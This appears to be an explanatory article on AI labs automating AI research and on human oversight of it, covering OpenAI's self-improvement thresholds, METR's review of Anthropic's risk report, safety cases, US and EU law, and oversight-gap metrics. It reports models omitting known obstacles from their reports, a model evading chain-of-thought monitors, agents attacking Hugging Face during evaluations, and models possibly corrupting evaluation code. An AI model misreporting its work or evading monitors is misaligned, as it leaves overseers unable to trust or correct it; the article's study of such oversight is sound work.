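UA.News reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company is considering policy changes that would preserve human control. But TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October version of the filing, interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic can pursue both recursive self-improvement and human control only if people can follow a research process that runs much faster than today's.

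### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. The framework requires stronger security at High. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

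OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra High for self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that Sol fell below High in that category, although the two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks.

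TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests behind the rating. They ask a model to:

- find the cause of failed OpenAI experiments from code and logs
- write a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip that still gives the same output
- shorten the training of a small language model
- improve an existing model within a fixed budget of time and computing power
- build a machine learning model that predicts well on examples it hasn't seen

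*2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, reports the results of what appears to be the third test. Astra cut training time by an average of 42.87%, making training about 1.75 times as fast, and Sol cut it by an average of 14.59%, making it about 1.17 times as fast.

All five tests start from a problem that somebody has already defined. None measures whether a model can detect a silent fault or identify experiments worth running. TheZvi considers the tests too narrow to give a great picture but good enough when combined with experience from internal use. The internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model is probably better evidence, since its question almost exactly matches the definition of High. But the poll can't show whether those researchers are right about how much the model helps them.

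A High rating didn't delay the release. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, tightened containment of internal training and evaluation, and restricted access to the less guarded configurations of Astra. It also said that such a model could do harm inside the company, for example by corrupting research that later decisions depend on. The model might alter evaluation code, generate unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. OpenAI points out that this could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm.

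Some evidence already supports part of that concern. OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent might report that the overnight run had recovered without mentioning that it couldn't restore the run's position in the data. An engineer who approved the repair based on that report would be making a human decision with incomplete information. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes such omissions harder to catch.

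### Evidence that a model or run is safe

Companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and how dangerous that is, so outside review is useful even when it has no legal force. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it.

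Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

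A single response can matter in a small survey, which can't rule out much even when everyone answers. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a certain job, up to about 14% of all staff could still think that it can, and they might be the people who use the model most skilfully.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. People might still make decisions at that stage but have much less time for each one. Later evidence supports this objection, since by October METR was measuring that kind of acceleration at Anthropic even though no work there was fully autonomous.

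METR accepted the low-risk conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But outsiders can't supply this kind of evidence for a model that only its developer uses.

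METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answer options, and other evidence that could show trouble earlier. In response, Anthropic prepared changes to the report. METR wrote a second review covering the changes it expected and published it alongside the original. The process improved the argument, but only after Anthropic had released the model.

A safety case applies the same idea before the risky step. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce them. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier RL runs continue. For the overnight run, the developer might argue that monitors cover every environment, that engineers can stop the run within minutes, and that graders can't see the chain of thought. Each claim would need evidence, such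 as a record of the last drill in which someone stopped the run.

OpenAI had no misalignment monitors on the evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its automatic stop failed on 20 September. Someone writing a safety case would have had to ask about both. But a safety case can become a formality that a busy team completes to get its chips back. METR's review suggests a remedy, which is to have the case read by someone who didn't write it and doesn't benefit from approving it.

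### What the law requires

Once it applies, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

But the article covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used as safety components of regulated products, or for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. AI research isn't on the list, so an agent that repairs training runs is probably outside Article 14, even if the run produces one of the world's most powerful models. If the same agent also rated engineers' performance, that function might count as high-risk, because the list includes software for managing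 workers.

The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. The Act's introductory text mentions models that train other models as one source of such risk. Companies can choose how much to rely on human review and how much on software to manage these risks.

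California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is more explicit about what happens inside a company. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law covers the overnight agent if it runs on a frontier model, but it doesn't require an engineer to approve what the agent does.

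The Californian law can also turn a promise into a legal duty, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. If Anthropic's framework said that a person must approve the design of every new frontier model, the company could be fined for skipping that approval. It could also amend the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The law gives cautious companies a way to bind themselves but may discourage others from promising anything specific. For a company that earns billions, a $1 million fine may cost less than delaying a large training run by a day.

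New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law, so it will probably have a similar effect inside laboratories. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

None of these laws requires a human decision before a company builds its next model. They mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose what they do. Some states have considered also requiring third-party audits. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat such proposals in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Ball told Axios in September that no such policy existed yet.

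### Measuring the oversight gap

A law or company policy that called for "adequate" human oversight would need a way to tell whether a laboratory had it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics that could help. Most of the team worked at GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI.

One definition of oversight is understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing agents' work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's research needs 100 hours of careful checking a day and gets 80. If agents raise the need to 300 hours and the company doubles its checking to 160, it could truthfully announce that it had doubled human oversight, even though the gap had grown from 20 hours to 140.

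Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor its agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human employees. Agents also free up researchers' time, and researchers could use some of it to check the agents' work. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers may instead spend that time making models more capable, which creates more work to oversee.

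Five of the metrics bear directly on human control, and Chan and colleagues rank them by how much effort they would take to collect:

| Metric | What it might show about the overnight agent | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether it decides to restart an expensive run | Lower |
| Researcher time allocation | How long engineers spend checking its repairs | Lower |
| AI permission lists | What it may do without approval | Lower |
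| AI subversion incidents | How often it gets around a restriction | Medium |
| Retrospectives on oversight | How many of its bad repairs passed review | Highest |

The last one is the most useful for finding out whether people catch mistakes, but companies are least likely to collect it because it takes the most work. The permission list would be easier to publish. Readers would learn more from it than from a general statement that humans remain involved, because it shows exactly where an agent needs approval.

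Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If agents make more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in agents' work, that is much more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a careless company. If four companies miss 1% of serious faults and a fifth misses 20%, the simple average of 4.8% hides how much worse the fifth company is.

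### Whether to require human control or limit the pace

Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter in a personal capacity, wants laws that require human control over AI development without restricting the use of AI in research. His argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of recursion.

In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making more or better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. He thinks it would be wrong to hand a company's research over to AI, however useful that might be, and that people should remain in control "not just in name but in actual fact".

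Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the laboratories and almost none of strong recursion. METR's finding concerned well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people very often specified them. He accepts that weak recursion could still make AI far more dangerous within about a year, so he supports outside evaluators inside companies, public reports of serious incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits of safety practices. But he argues that a ban on using AI to improve AI would deprive society of new medicines and materials, and would also harm safety because laboratories need AI to monitor their agents and study alignment. The need for AI monitoring is hard to dispute when one company's agents make a billion decisions a month.

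Others think the speed of progress is itself a danger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. According to The Next Web, Pachocki wants regulators to make laboratories publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. People who favour stronger limits can also point to Kaplan's explanation for dropping the pause commitment. If one company can't stop while its competitors continue, only a rule that binds all of them will make stopping possible.

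The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the employees' letter and found empirical support for its claim that companies are rapidly automating research. It considered the letter's claims about danger and pacing more uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a faster trend, but as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. IFP also worries that if governments do nothing until a disaster, they might then adopt crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

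IFP proposes that experts specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold. If a company crossed it, incentives would shift chips and staff from that research to safety work and defences, or to making existing AI more widely available. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. In the meantime, IFP wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage these risks, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers.

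This position is closer to Ball's than the public argument suggests, since both call for more disclosure without a ban on AI-assisted research. They differ over whether a government should ever slow research that people still control. Ball's case is strongest if weak and strong recursion are easy to tell apart. At Anthropic, though, the change has been gradual, with Claude leading more of the work each month while people supervise, so there may be no clear moment when supervision becomes a formality.

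A law that required actual control would therefore need a test for it, such as a comprehension audit. An engineer with two months to understand a new model's design might pass, but might fail if agents produced a new design every week. The company could then hire more people, find better ways to explain the work, or wait until its staff had caught up. If the first two weren't enough, it would have to wait, so even a law that only required human control would slow research down.
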